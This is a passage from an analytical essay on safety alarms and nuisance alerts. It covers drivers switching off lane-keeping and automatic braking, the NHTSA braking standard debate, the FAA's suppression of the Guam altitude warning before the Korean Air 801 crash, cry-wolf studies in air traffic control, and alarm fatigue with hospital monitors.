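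Neither survey measures how much of the time a feature is off. If the 42% of British drivers who turn off lane-keeping do so on one trip in ten, perhaps when they drive down a narrow lane, the feature is off for about 4% of all trips. The 13% of cars in which IIHS found lane systems off could then represent a greater loss of protection, because some of those systems may have been off for months. But if the British drivers turn lane-keeping off on every trip, it is off for 42% of trips. The loss also depends on the kind of trip, since turning the feature off to drive slowly past parked cars removes less protection than turning it off on a fast rural road.

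In a European fleet of over 30,000 cars that made more than 12 million trips, only 0.2% of the cars had automatic braking switched off more than ten times, according to Volkswagen's data. Carmakers calculated from this that drivers switched it off on less than 0.005% of trips. The Volkswagen data appears in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, answers objections to its braking rule.

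That calculation looks too favourable. In a fleet of 30,000, the 0.2% is 60 cars. At a minimum of 11 times each, they account for 660 trips, or 0.0055% of 12 million, and that excludes anyone who switched automatic braking off less often. Rounding could explain the difference, but only if hardly any other drivers ever used the switch. Even at the upper limit, with those 60 drivers switching it off on every trip and everyone else doing so ten times, the total would be under 3% of trips.

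| Source | What the figure counts | Lane system off | Automatic braking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, United States | Cars inspected at dealers | 13% | 4% (including collision warning) |
| Which?, Britain | Users who turn it off at least some of the time | 42% | 34% |
| AAMI, as Smy reports, Australia | Drivers who have turned it off | About 9% | About 3% |
| Volkswagen, as NHTSA reports, Europe | Trips | No figure | Under 3% |

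The British and Volkswagen figures for automatic braking can both be right, because a third of drivers could have turned it off a few times each but left it on for nearly all their trips.

### Switching back on at every start

The European Union's General Safety Regulation requires new cars to have features including speed assistance, emergency lane-keeping and automatic braking. Drivers may switch them off, but the features must turn back on the next time the car starts. According to IIHS, speed assistance must give at least a visual alert, followed by sound or vibration.

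Automatic reset stops a brief bypass from becoming a long one, a common problem with machine guards in German factories. A driver who turns off lane-keeping for roadworks and forgets about it gets it back after the next stop. But a driver who thinks the system is wrong on every journey has to turn it off each time. This may be one reason so many British owners say they use the switch, although Which? did not test that explanation.

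Safety ratings give carmakers another reason to make features sensitive and turn them on by default. Haghani and colleagues say that manufacturers make lane-keeping turn back on partly to keep high scores from Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings. Which? reported in 2025 that Euro NCAP awarded points for simply fitting some features and tested others under controlled conditions. A test in which the car either stops for a dummy or hits it rewards early intervention, but doesn't measure how often the car intervenes unnecessarily in everyday driving. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Which? that cars that intervene sooner are often easier to insure but more annoying to drive.

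Euro NCAP has tried to change this incentive. Which? reported that Euro NCAP would add driving on real roads to its tests from January 2026 and take driver-friendliness into account, partly to stop manufacturers designing features merely to pass the test. Haghani and colleagues report that the Australasian programme, ANCAP, has found some cars whose lane-keeping steers abruptly and is hard for the driver to override. A rating that marks such cars down would give manufacturers a reason to reduce excess caution before any customer complains.

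Some manufacturers have responded to complaints. Smy reports that the Chinese brand Leapmotor recalibrated features on its C10 after customers and journalists called them too sensitive, even though the car had five stars from ANCAP. Mitsubishi made the driver monitoring in its Triton pickup less sensitive in 2024.

### An American rule without an off switch

American regulators chose to prevent drivers from turning off automatic braking. Congress ordered a braking standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires cars to brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and with a pedestrian at up to 73 km/h.

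In track tests, the car must not touch the target. In one test, it approaches a stationary dummy car at up to 80 km/h and the tester does not brake. In another version, it approaches at up to 100 km/h and the tester brakes moderately one second after the warning. In a third test, the car follows another at 50 or 80 km/h, 12 to 40 metres behind, until the leading car brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g. Testers may choose any values within these ranges. Pedestrian tests use adult and child mannequins, and some take place in near-darkness.

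NHTSA's requirement that cars avoid contact in every test run resembles a worst-case guarantee. Its assumptions include a dry, level track and no fog, and nobody can test every combination of speed and distance. Carmakers asked NHTSA to accept some failures, for example by passing a car that avoided contact in at least five of seven runs. A car that avoids contact nine times in ten would pass that test 97% of the time, but would avoid contact in all seven runs only 48% of the time. NHTSA refused, partly because existing cars had already shown they could avoid contact.

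The standard contains two tests for needless braking, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews use to cover trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The car fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking, so it can brake gently without need and still pass. NHTSA chose these scenes because it considered them the most common and they address known engineering problems, but it concedes that they are not comprehensive. The tests also can't measure how often a car brakes needlessly. A car that does so once every 50,000 kilometres would almost always pass both tests, yet an average driver would still experience it about once every few years.

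Manufacturers may not fit a control whose only purpose is to turn automatic braking off, except in police vehicles. Other settings, such as tow mode or low-range four-wheel drive, may turn it off as a side effect, but it must normally come back on at the next start. Carmakers wanted an off switch for racetracks, parades, off-road driving and places where the road layout causes false alarms, and they cited the Volkswagen data to show that hardly anyone would misuse it. NHTSA replied that European roads and drivers are different, and that a well-designed system should detect something like an overhanging kayak and deactivate itself.

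Volkswagen's data supports the carmakers on this point, even with the higher limit of 3%. If American drivers behaved similarly, banning the switch would add very little protection. The regulator would have a better argument if future systems braked needlessly more often than Volkswagen's did, because more drivers would then want to turn them off. But the ban would then force drivers to keep a worse system on.

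### Would the rule cause needless braking?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, said that avoiding contact at higher speeds requires cars to predict collisions earlier, and that earlier predictions will more often be wrong. Toyota added that no system can determine what the driver ahead intends to do. The Alliance calculated that in one pedestrian test, a car would have about 0.35 seconds to detect somebody stepping out from behind an obstruction and start braking. A human driver following behind can't react that quickly, so if the car braked when nobody was there, the one behind might hit it.

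NHTSA called these objections largely speculative, because no carmaker had supplied evidence of how much false braking would increase. NHTSA had no such evidence either, and in its cost-benefit analysis it assumed that false braking would be as common under the rule as in existing cars. It argued that an increase was unlikely to matter because the rule's benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs. If a particular model did brake needlessly, NHTSA could investigate it and seek a recall.

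The 17-to-21 ratio compares the rule with having no rule, but Toyota and Volkswagen had proposed a slightly weaker version that would allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA estimated that in pedestrian crashes, this version would lead to one more death, three more serious injuries and 2,192 more minor injuries each year, and would lose 4.9% of the rule's pedestrian benefits. For pedestrians, the benefit of less needless braking would therefore only have to outweigh that 4.9% loss to justify the weaker version.

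The allowance probably wouldn't avoid much, however. To stop completely from 80 km/h at 0.9 g, a car must start braking about 1.26 seconds before it would hit the obstacle. If it may hit the obstacle at 10 km/h, it can wait until about 1.24 seconds. The extra 0.02 seconds will rarely be enough to find out whether a pedestrian is going to stop. The allowance would mainly help cars that narrowly fail the test, and would hardly change how early the software has to decide.

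The requirement to avoid collisions at high speed matters far more. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) explains that, under a voluntary pledge 20 carmakers made in 2016, a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a 25 mph test. With hard braking, a system can do that with about 0.4 seconds of warning. To pass the new rule's 80 km/h test, the software must decide to brake more than three times as far in advance.

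Whether this leads to more false alarms depends on how quickly the technology improves. A carmaker that makes its cars brake earlier with the same sensors and software should expect more needless braking. Better sensors and software can allow earlier braking without this problem, and NHTSA was counting on them. It pointed to IIHS tests in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided it in every run rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024. This shows that carmakers can quickly improve detection when somebody tests it, but not what happened to false alarms over the same year, which is what the two sides disagree about.

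### Complaints about braking and crashes prevented

Some cars already on the road brake for no visible reason. NHTSA investigated two groups of Hondas for this. The larger investigation covered nearly 3 million cars, according to AP News' *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* (2024). NHTSA counted 1,294 complaints about CR-Vs and Accords in that case, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes the smaller investigation, which covered about 295,000 Insights and Passports, with 475 reports and three alleged crashes.

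Honda said some of these customers might not have understood the system's limitations. Many owners said that dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or told them it was normal operation. Honda and the dealers may both have been sincere, because a system with a cautious threshold can brake for a harmless object while working as designed, and a mechanic won't find a broken part.

A third investigation covered 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to the regulator and 25,731 reports from Tesla, with no crashes or injuries. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026. The regulator received fewer than one complaint for every twenty reports from Tesla, so complaints are evidently a poor guide to how often cars brake for no reason. Unreported incidents would make the true number higher still.

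The benefits of automatic braking are easier to find in crash data. Smy cites an American research partnership, PARTS, which found that it contributed to a 46% reduction in rear-end crashes. Versions that detect pedestrians reduced collisions with them and other vulnerable road users by 9%. Haghani and colleagues report a 50% reduction in rear-end collisions in the United States, compared with 27% for collision warnings without automatic braking. They also cite an international study that found a reduction of only 10.7%, but that study included crashes at intersections.

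False braking seems very unlikely to cancel out a benefit of this size. Rear-end crashes are common, and the 31 crashes alleged in the Honda complaints are few among nearly 3 million cars, even if the true number is many times higher. But these studies measured systems that carmakers had tuned before the new rule, so while the results support fitting automatic braking, they don't show whether it should intervene earlier.

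Haghani and colleagues report that lane-keeping, which drivers most dislike, had the largest effect in the international study, cutting crash rates by 19.1%. IIHS estimated that lane systems could address up to 23% of fatal crashes, but said in 2024 that they had reduced insurance claims and police-reported crashes less than front crash prevention had. One reason may be that drivers switch them off. Another is that in about a third of lane-drift crashes, the driver is incapacitated, for example by sleep or illness, and may not be able to respond to a warning or take back control.

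Drivers can also rely too much on a feature they like. The same international study linked adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, to an 8% higher crash rate. Haghani and colleagues suggest that drivers may pay less attention while using it, or use it in traffic too complex for the system.

### Where the braking rule stands

In November 2024, NHTSA rejected most of the carmakers' requests, but it corrected the hidden-pedestrian test after confirming that permitted variations in the set-up could make it stricter than intended. The Alliance's president said the decision would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" (quoted in Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The Alliance sued in January 2025, and in February the court paused the case at the government's request while the new Trump administration reviewed the rule.

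On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, administrator Jonathan Morrison says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. This weakens NHTSA's earlier argument that rapid improvement would let carmakers meet the standard in time. It also makes the carmakers' warning about false alarms more plausible, though it isn't direct evidence for it.

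Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and said it put road users in further danger. New cars would still have automatic braking. IIHS announced on 2 December that all 20 carmakers had met their 2016 pledge to fit it to at least 95% of their light vehicles, and many current systems perform far better than the pledge required. But drivers would wait longer for systems that brake reliably at higher speeds and for pedestrians at night.

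NHTSA set the no-contact standard without an estimate of needless braking or the risks it creates, and has since also asked carmakers and the public for data on both. Carmakers can best provide these estimates, since their cars can record when automatic braking starts and whether the driver was already braking or pressed the accelerator to override it.

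## The altitude warning switched off at Guam

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, turned off an altitude warning that covered every plane approaching the airport on the Pacific island of Guam. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into a hill on the island, and 228 of the 254 people on board died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, reconstructed the flight in *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000). The Boeing 747 was approaching at night through heavy rain. The airport's glideslope, a radio signal that shows pilots the correct angle of descent, was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps. They had to stay at or above 2,000 feet until they passed one radio beacon and 1,440 feet until they passed a second. The captain, who had said he was sleepy, went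 below both limits too early, and the plane hit Nimitz Hill about three miles from the airport.

### How the warning works

A minimum safe altitude warning system runs on air traffic controllers' computers, not in the cockpit. Radar gives the plane's position, and a transponder on board reports its altitude. The software looks up the lowest safe altitude for that position in a stored terrain map. If the plane is below that altitude, or the software predicts that it soon will be, an alarm sounds and a warning appears on the controller's screen. The controller then has to warn the pilot. Near a runway, where planes have to fly low, the Guam software could instead compare the plane's altitude with a sloping line just below the normal descent path.

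Some false alarms come from the software's altitude prediction. If a plane is descending at 1,400 feet per minute, software that predicts 30 seconds ahead will place it 700 feet lower, even if the pilot will level off after 200 feet. An approach flown in steps includes several descents like this.

The terrain map also causes needless alarms. In a study for the FAA, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) report that the map's grid cells are larger than necessary. A cell's safe altitude has to clear any hill inside it, so a plane over flat ground elsewhere in a large cell can set off the alarm. They also quote a controller who told a pilot that the local grid had the wrong altitudes and that the system "starts going bananas" during a normal approach.

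The FAA told the NTSB that it had turned off the warning at Guam because of the number of nuisance alarms, but it could not give a more exact reason. The settings probably caused at least some of those alarms, since technicians later reduced the number by adjusting the settings.

### A temporary fix that lasted until the crash

The FAA installed the Guam system in 1990 to cover everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. In March 1993, staff prepared new settings that suppressed every alarm within 54 nautical miles. The warning then worked only in a ring one nautical mile wide, which was 3.6% of the original area and far from the runway.

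According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its Technical Center reportedly agreed to use these settings until they found a better solution. Nobody documented the agreement. The Technical Center delivered the modified software in January 1994, and it went into operation in February 1995.

Three offices took part in this decision and had almost two years to reconsider it before it took effect, whereas a machinist may defeat a guard in a moment of frustration. The FAA then had several chances to reverse it. In July 1995, its inspectors noted that the warning was inhibited, but because the FAA had no established policy on operating these systems, they recorded this as "informational", which required no action. New software in April 1996 kept the same settings, and inspectors did not mention them in another inspection in April 1997.

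National reviews did not help either. In 1989, an airliner approaching Kansas City hit power cables inside a zone where the local settings suppressed the alarm. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such zones small, and the FAA changed its guidance. The NTSB closed the matter as resolved in January 1994, the same month the Technical Center delivered the software that suppressed alarms across almost all of Guam's airspace. After a 1994 crash near Washington, the FAA reviewed the settings at 190 sites. Its records show that it reviewed Guam's in July 1995, five months after the suppression took effect.

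The FAA restored the warning at Guam 17 days after the crash. Even with the improved settings, controllers still got about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have had about 16,000 in the two and a half years when the warning was off, a period with one crash. Controllers understandably wanted fewer alarms, but the speed of the repair suggests that the FAA could have reduced the number much earlier without suppressing the warning.

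### What a working alarm could have changed

FAA technicians and NTSB investigators ran the flight's radar data through the software with its original settings and found that the alarm would have gone off at 1:41:22, as the plane passed through 1,700 feet, 64 seconds before impact. A second, cruder system covering the wider region was still working, but its first warning appeared only six seconds before impact and made no sound.

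The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds of warning would have been enough. The approach controller had already handed the plane to the airport tower, so he would have had to alert the tower controller, who would then have radioed the crew. He was also on a call to another control centre until 1:41:30. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite research in which messages between controllers and pilots about manoeuvres took about 11 seconds, and a plane set up for landing needed 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. If the controller had finished his call first and each message had taken 11 seconds, the plane could have been climbing about 42 seconds after the alarm. That leaves about 22 seconds for delays in noticing, understanding or acting on the warning.

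Even if the tower had warned the crew that they were too low, they might not have responded. The FAA's *Korean Airlines Flight 801, HL7468* recounts that when their own ground proximity warning alerted them to their rate of descent, the first officer said the rate was okay. He called for the crew to abandon the landing only seven seconds before impact, and the captain took a few more seconds to respond. A warning from the tower would have come earlier and been harder to misinterpret, but the captain was tired and might still not have acted on it.

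The controller could also have seen the problem without an alarm. He was still responsible for watching the plane, and the radar screen beside him would have shown it crossing the first beacon almost 800 feet too low. The NTSB called his performance substandard and said he might have prevented the accident by following procedures.

The NTSB placed most of the responsibility on the crew. It gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly, and the first officer's and flight engineer's failure to monitor him. The captain's fatigue and Korean Air's inadequate training contributed to those failures. The NTSB also found that the FAA contributed to the accident through its "intentional inhibition" of the warning and its failure to manage the system adequately.

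### Fewer alarms or louder ones

Individual controllers had also been silencing the warning. In October 1996, a small plane crashed in Maryland, killing three people. The system had issued four alerts, but none of the controllers in the room handling the flight remembered seeing or hearing them. An investigator who visited the room after the crash found that somebody had taped heavy paper over its only alarm speaker.

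In April 1997, the NTSB asked the FAA to check its speakers and brief controllers on how to respond to alerts. The FAA ordered supervisors to inspect the speakers every shift and remove anything muffling them. Guam's staff were briefed on 18 July, 19 days before the crash, but their main system could not raise an alarm for a plane anywhere near the airport.

After the crash, FAA test flights at 23 sites revealed another area, in South Carolina, where the warning was suppressed and nobody had known. In a separate survey of ten facilities, the FAA found two where the alarm altitudes were hundreds of feet too low. It began to check the warning during routine inspections and test flights, and took central control of software changes. These measures make it harder for an organisation to forget that it has switched off a safeguard, but they don't reduce false alarms.

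The NTSB also said controllers should be able to mute an alarm temporarily to show that they had noticed it, but not suppress it permanently. The FAA's next system let controllers silence the sound with a key while the visual warning stayed on the screen. It still allowed them to suppress alarms for a particular plane or workstation, but it recorded each time they did.

In July 2006, after 11 investigations of accidents in which controllers had missed alerts or not responded properly, the NTSB asked the FAA to redesign its altitude and collision warnings to get controllers' attention reliably. Allendoerfer and colleagues warned that making the alarms more noticeable without reducing false alarms would probably be ineffective and might make things worse. They argued that suppressing too few nuisance alarms might be riskier than suppressing too many, but the NTSB had been pressing the FAA to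 shrink the areas where it suppressed them.

Under their compromise, a controller could silence an alert, but it would return if the danger grew, for example if the software predicted that two planes would get too close within 45 seconds rather than 75. Controllers could not silence an alert that already met the stricter condition. With this design at Guam, controllers could have dismissed minor alarms one at a time without losing the warning for every later flight.

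The design of these alerts is still under review. AVweb's *NTSB DCA midair collision was preventable* reports that in January 2026, after a collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport, the NTSB recommended changes to conflict alerts, which warn controllers that two planes may come too close.

### What false alarms do to people in experiments

The case for reducing nuisance alarms relies partly on the cry-wolf effect, which psychologists have tested in laboratories. In 1995, Bliss and colleagues reported that people tend to match their response rate to an alarm's reliability, answering about a quarter of alarms if only a quarter are real.

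This is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are real, because answering a quarter of them at random means missing three-quarters of the real hazards. If every alarm is equally likely to be real, it makes sense to answer either all of them or none, depending on how much worse it is to miss a hazard than to make a check. With one real hazard in 16,000 alarms, answering them all is worthwhile if a missed hazard is more than 16,000 times as bad as a check, and a plane crash is far worse than 16,000 glances at a radar screen.

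Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms do more harm than misses. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help. The others had an automated aid that announced failures:

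- The perfect aid made no mistakes.
- The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms.
- The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but announced only eight of the 40 failures.

The researchers told the students which kind of mistake to expect. The report and false-report rates below combine the students' responses when the aid sounded an alarm and when it stayed silent.

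| Aid | Real failures the students reported | Trials without a failure in which they reported one | Time to respond to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | 7% | 0.41 s |
| False-alarm-prone | 93% | About 30% | 1.69 s |
| Miss-prone | About 96% | 18% | 0.37 s |

Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took about four times as long to respond to true alarms as those with the perfect aid. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, and Dixon and colleagues think they were slower because they checked the gauge first. Most of their errors came from believing false alarms, which they did about a third of the time.

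The miss-prone aid overlooked 80% of failures, yet students who used it caught almost all of them, because they knew they had to watch the gauge themselves. This is evidence against judging a safety system only by its own catch rate. The experiment also favoured an aid that misses hazards, because the students had constant practice at finding failures and knew the aid was poor. Someone whose aid misses one hazard a year would have much less reason to keep looking.

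False alarms also made the students trust the aid less when it was silent. On trials with no fault and no alert, students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked the target less accurately than those with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots also complied less with a traffic alert as it became more prone to false alarms, but their tracking improved.

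### What controllers do with real alerts

Allendoerfer and colleagues examined recordings of 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings at American control facilities. At facilities handling planes near airports, controllers did not respond to 61% of the altitude warnings. Across all facilities, when controllers did respond to an altitude warning, they had acted before it appeared in 68% of cases. The researchers counted both the warnings that got no response and those that appeared after the controller had acted, and estimated that up to 87% of the altitude warnings near airports were unnecessary. For planes flying between airports, the estimate was 97%.

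The 87% and 97% figures can include warnings that were correct but redundant, such as one that came after a controller had already seen that a plane was too low and told it to climb. The researchers also counted a warning as a nuisance if controllers ignored it and no safety error resulted, so their method can't show whether the controllers had judged the warning correctly or had stopped paying attention and been lucky.

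In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested directly for the cry-wolf effect. Using flight data from around 495 real conflict alerts, they found that 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that those controllers responded more slowly. Instead, controllers often changed a plane's course before the alert appeared.

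The researchers had expected a cry-wolf effect because earlier studies had found one in other fields, including health care. They concluded that the alert software did not need substantial changes, whereas Allendoerfer and colleagues had said that reducing nuisance alerts should be a top priority.

### Why the laboratory and the control room differ

The proportion of false alarms can't explain the difference, because it was nearly the same in both cases. The laboratory aid prone to false alarms was right in 40 of its 72 alarms, or 56%, and 55% of the real-world conflict alerts were right.

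The most plausible explanation is that controllers can see the hazard well without the alarm. Their main job is to watch planes on a screen and predict where they will go, so an alert usually confirms or contradicts something they have already considered. The students had to divide their attention between the joystick and a confusing gauge, so they needed the aid more. The controllers' behaviour partly supports this. When a conflict was harder to visualise, they relied more on the absence of an alert as a sign that all was well, but they were also less likely to act on the alerts they received.

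The field study could also have missed an effect as small as the one in the laboratory, where students with the false-alarm-prone aid were about 1.3 seconds slower than those with the perfect aid. According to Allendoerfer and colleagues, en route radar updated a plane's position only every 12 seconds, so flight data would hardly show such a short delay. The delay would also rarely matter, since controllers often have a minute or more to act. The field study compared centres with one another, and an earlier version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered only five. If false alerts had worsened responses equally at every centre, including the one with 28%, the comparison would not have revealed it.

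The samples are also too small to rule out a rare but deadly lapse. Allendoerfer and colleagues found no safety errors after any of the 2,053 alerts in their larger sample, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with an error rate as high as about one in 700 alerts. False alarms could therefore have dulled controllers' responses in the NTSB's 11 accidents, even if most controllers respond well on most days. But the NTSB chose those cases because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often such lapses happen.

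The lack of a measurable cry-wolf effect is also a weak reason to tolerate false alarms. At Guam, staff found the alarms enough of a nuisance to have them switched off, which removed the airport's protection however well controllers would have responded to a warning.

Some systems produce a much higher share of false alarms than those at the American centres did. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, about one a day, and experts judged 313 of them false. The study raises the cry-wolf effect as a possible danger. These controllers would be a much harder test of it than the American ones, who could expect about half their alerts to be real.

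## Hospital monitor alarms and prescription warnings

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues found in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015) that 99% of bedside alarms about a patient's condition on a general ward in an American children's hospital needed no action. About the same share of alerts in West African airspace were false, but controllers there received roughly one a day, while a nurse can hear one every few minutes. A nurse is also often out of the patient's room, with no other sign that something is wrong, whereas a controller can watch the plane on a screen.

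Doctors also get warnings when they prescribe drugs on a computer. Xie, Liu and He (2026) argue in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that researchers should treat these warnings separately from monitor alarms, because the two come from different sources and call for different responses. A monitor alarm means something may already be wrong with the patient, while a prescription warning appears before the patient has received the drug.

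### How a monitor raises an alarm

In intensive care, electrodes on the patient's chest pick up the heart's electrical activity, and other sensors measure breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. A limit alarm goes off when a measurement stays outside set limits for a few seconds. A rhythm alarm goes off when software detects an abnormal heartbeat, and a technical alarm signals an equipment problem such as a loose electrode. Some alarms only display a message, while the most serious ones sound until somebody silences them.

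*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) lists the alarm settings at the University of California, San Francisco. A heart rate below 50 or above 130 beats per minute set off an alarm, as did an oxygen saturation below 90%. Monitors also checked for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers and can stop the heart from pumping properly. Six such beats in a row at 100 per minute or more, which take at most 3.6 seconds, were enough to set off that alarm.

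These thresholds are set to miss nothing. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* attributes them to a desire for high performance and to fear of legal liability. A manufacturer may be sued if a patient dies without an alarm, but is unlikely to be sued over a false one. False alarms also seem a minor problem in a hospital, because a nurse can easily check the patient. *Hospital Is Not the Home* points out that a false alarm from a patient monitored at home may mean waking the patient or sending a paramedic, so home systems have to be more selective.

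This reasoning treats each limit on its own, but a patient in intensive care has many. If ten independent limits each had a 5% chance of causing a false alarm in a given hour, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Staff could adjust the limits to suit the patient, but according to *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management*, they commonly keep the manufacturer's presets or the previous shift's settings.

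### A month of alarms in San Francisco

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in a university hospital's five adult intensive care units in March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. Their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. The hospital had already restricted sound to the alarms it considered clinically important, but 381,560 were still audible. With an average of 66 beds in use each day, that was 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or one about every eight minutes.

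Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 alarms for six types of heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. They could see all seven available leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles, and could check them against blood pressure and oxygen readings.

| Alarm | What the software looks for | Alarms | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat for about 5–6 seconds | 792 | 67% |
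| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic waves without distinct beats | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | At least six beats from the lower chambers, at 100 a minute or more | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | At least six such beats, at 50–100 a minute | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | At least three such beats, at 50 a minute or less | 1,260 | 97% |

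One patient accounted for 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too, so one patient does not explain the result. The study can't show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed, because the researchers checked only alarms that had gone off.

The outlier's heartbeat produced a weak signal in six of the seven leads but a good one in the seventh, which the software could have used. In 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms, a heartbeat was likewise visible in at least one lead. Software that read every lead could avoid many of these alarms without loosening its threshold. Movement caused other false alarms. Toothbrushing, for example, can look like a lethal rhythm in every lead but one.

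Some of the excess alarms came from settings that did not suit the patient. One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit or muted the rhythm alarm, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that monitors detect such repetition and offer the nurse a new limit. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes a similar tool, which displays a notice when staff keep silencing alarms for the same measurement but leaves any change to the nurse.

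### True alarms that need no action

An alarm can be correct and still require no action from the nurse. Clinicians call these alarms non-actionable, and many studies count them together with false ones.

Drew and colleagues found 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. One patient had 334 of them, and an implanted device quickly ended each episode. Of the other 168 episodes, 93% lasted less than 30 seconds, too brief to need drugs under treatment guidelines. The remaining 12 were all life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died. Three of those five had asked not to be resuscitated or had a do-not-resuscitate order.

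Waiting 30 seconds before raising this alarm would eliminate all 156 true but unnecessary alarms, but it would also delay the alarms for all 12 emergencies. Drew and colleagues considered that wait too extreme. A ten-second wait would have eliminated 85% of the 168 alarms, and the hospital's head of cardiac electrophysiology wanted an alarm for any episode of that length. Whether a few seconds matter depends partly on how quickly somebody responds to the alarm.

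### How long nurses take to respond

Bonafide and colleagues put up to six cameras in each patient's room and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms went off. When a potentially critical alarm started with no clinician in the room, they measured how long a nurse took to enter or look in. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had had in the previous two hours.

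| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more such alarms as after fewer than 30, although the 80-or-more group contained only 27 alarms. On the ward, the median barely changed, but the slow responses became much slower. A ten-second delay in the alarm itself seems minor compared with these waits.

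Hospitals call this alarm fatigue, their version of the cry-wolf effect from laboratory studies. But workload could produce the same pattern. A very sick child sets off more alarms and gives the nurse more to do, and the nurse may also be busy with another patient. The study was too small to adjust for this. Eighty alarms in two hours is one every 90 seconds on average, and a nurse with up to four patients couldn't go to the room each time, however much they trusted the monitor.

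A larger follow-up, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), found an average response time of over ten minutes. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about one in 235. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses came faster if they had only one patient, which suggests that workload matters. They also came faster if they had previously responded to an alarm that needed intervention. This is consistent with nurses learning from experience how far to trust an alarm, though those patients may also have been sicker.

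Nurses often have a good reason not to respond to an alarm. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) observed how nurses made these decisions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms*, the study's nine nurses chose not to respond to 67% of alarms, most often because the situation was reassuring, such as when a medical team was already in the room. They thought 7% of alarms required intervention. "Failed" in the headline is therefore misleading for many of these cases.

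### Silenced alarms and deaths

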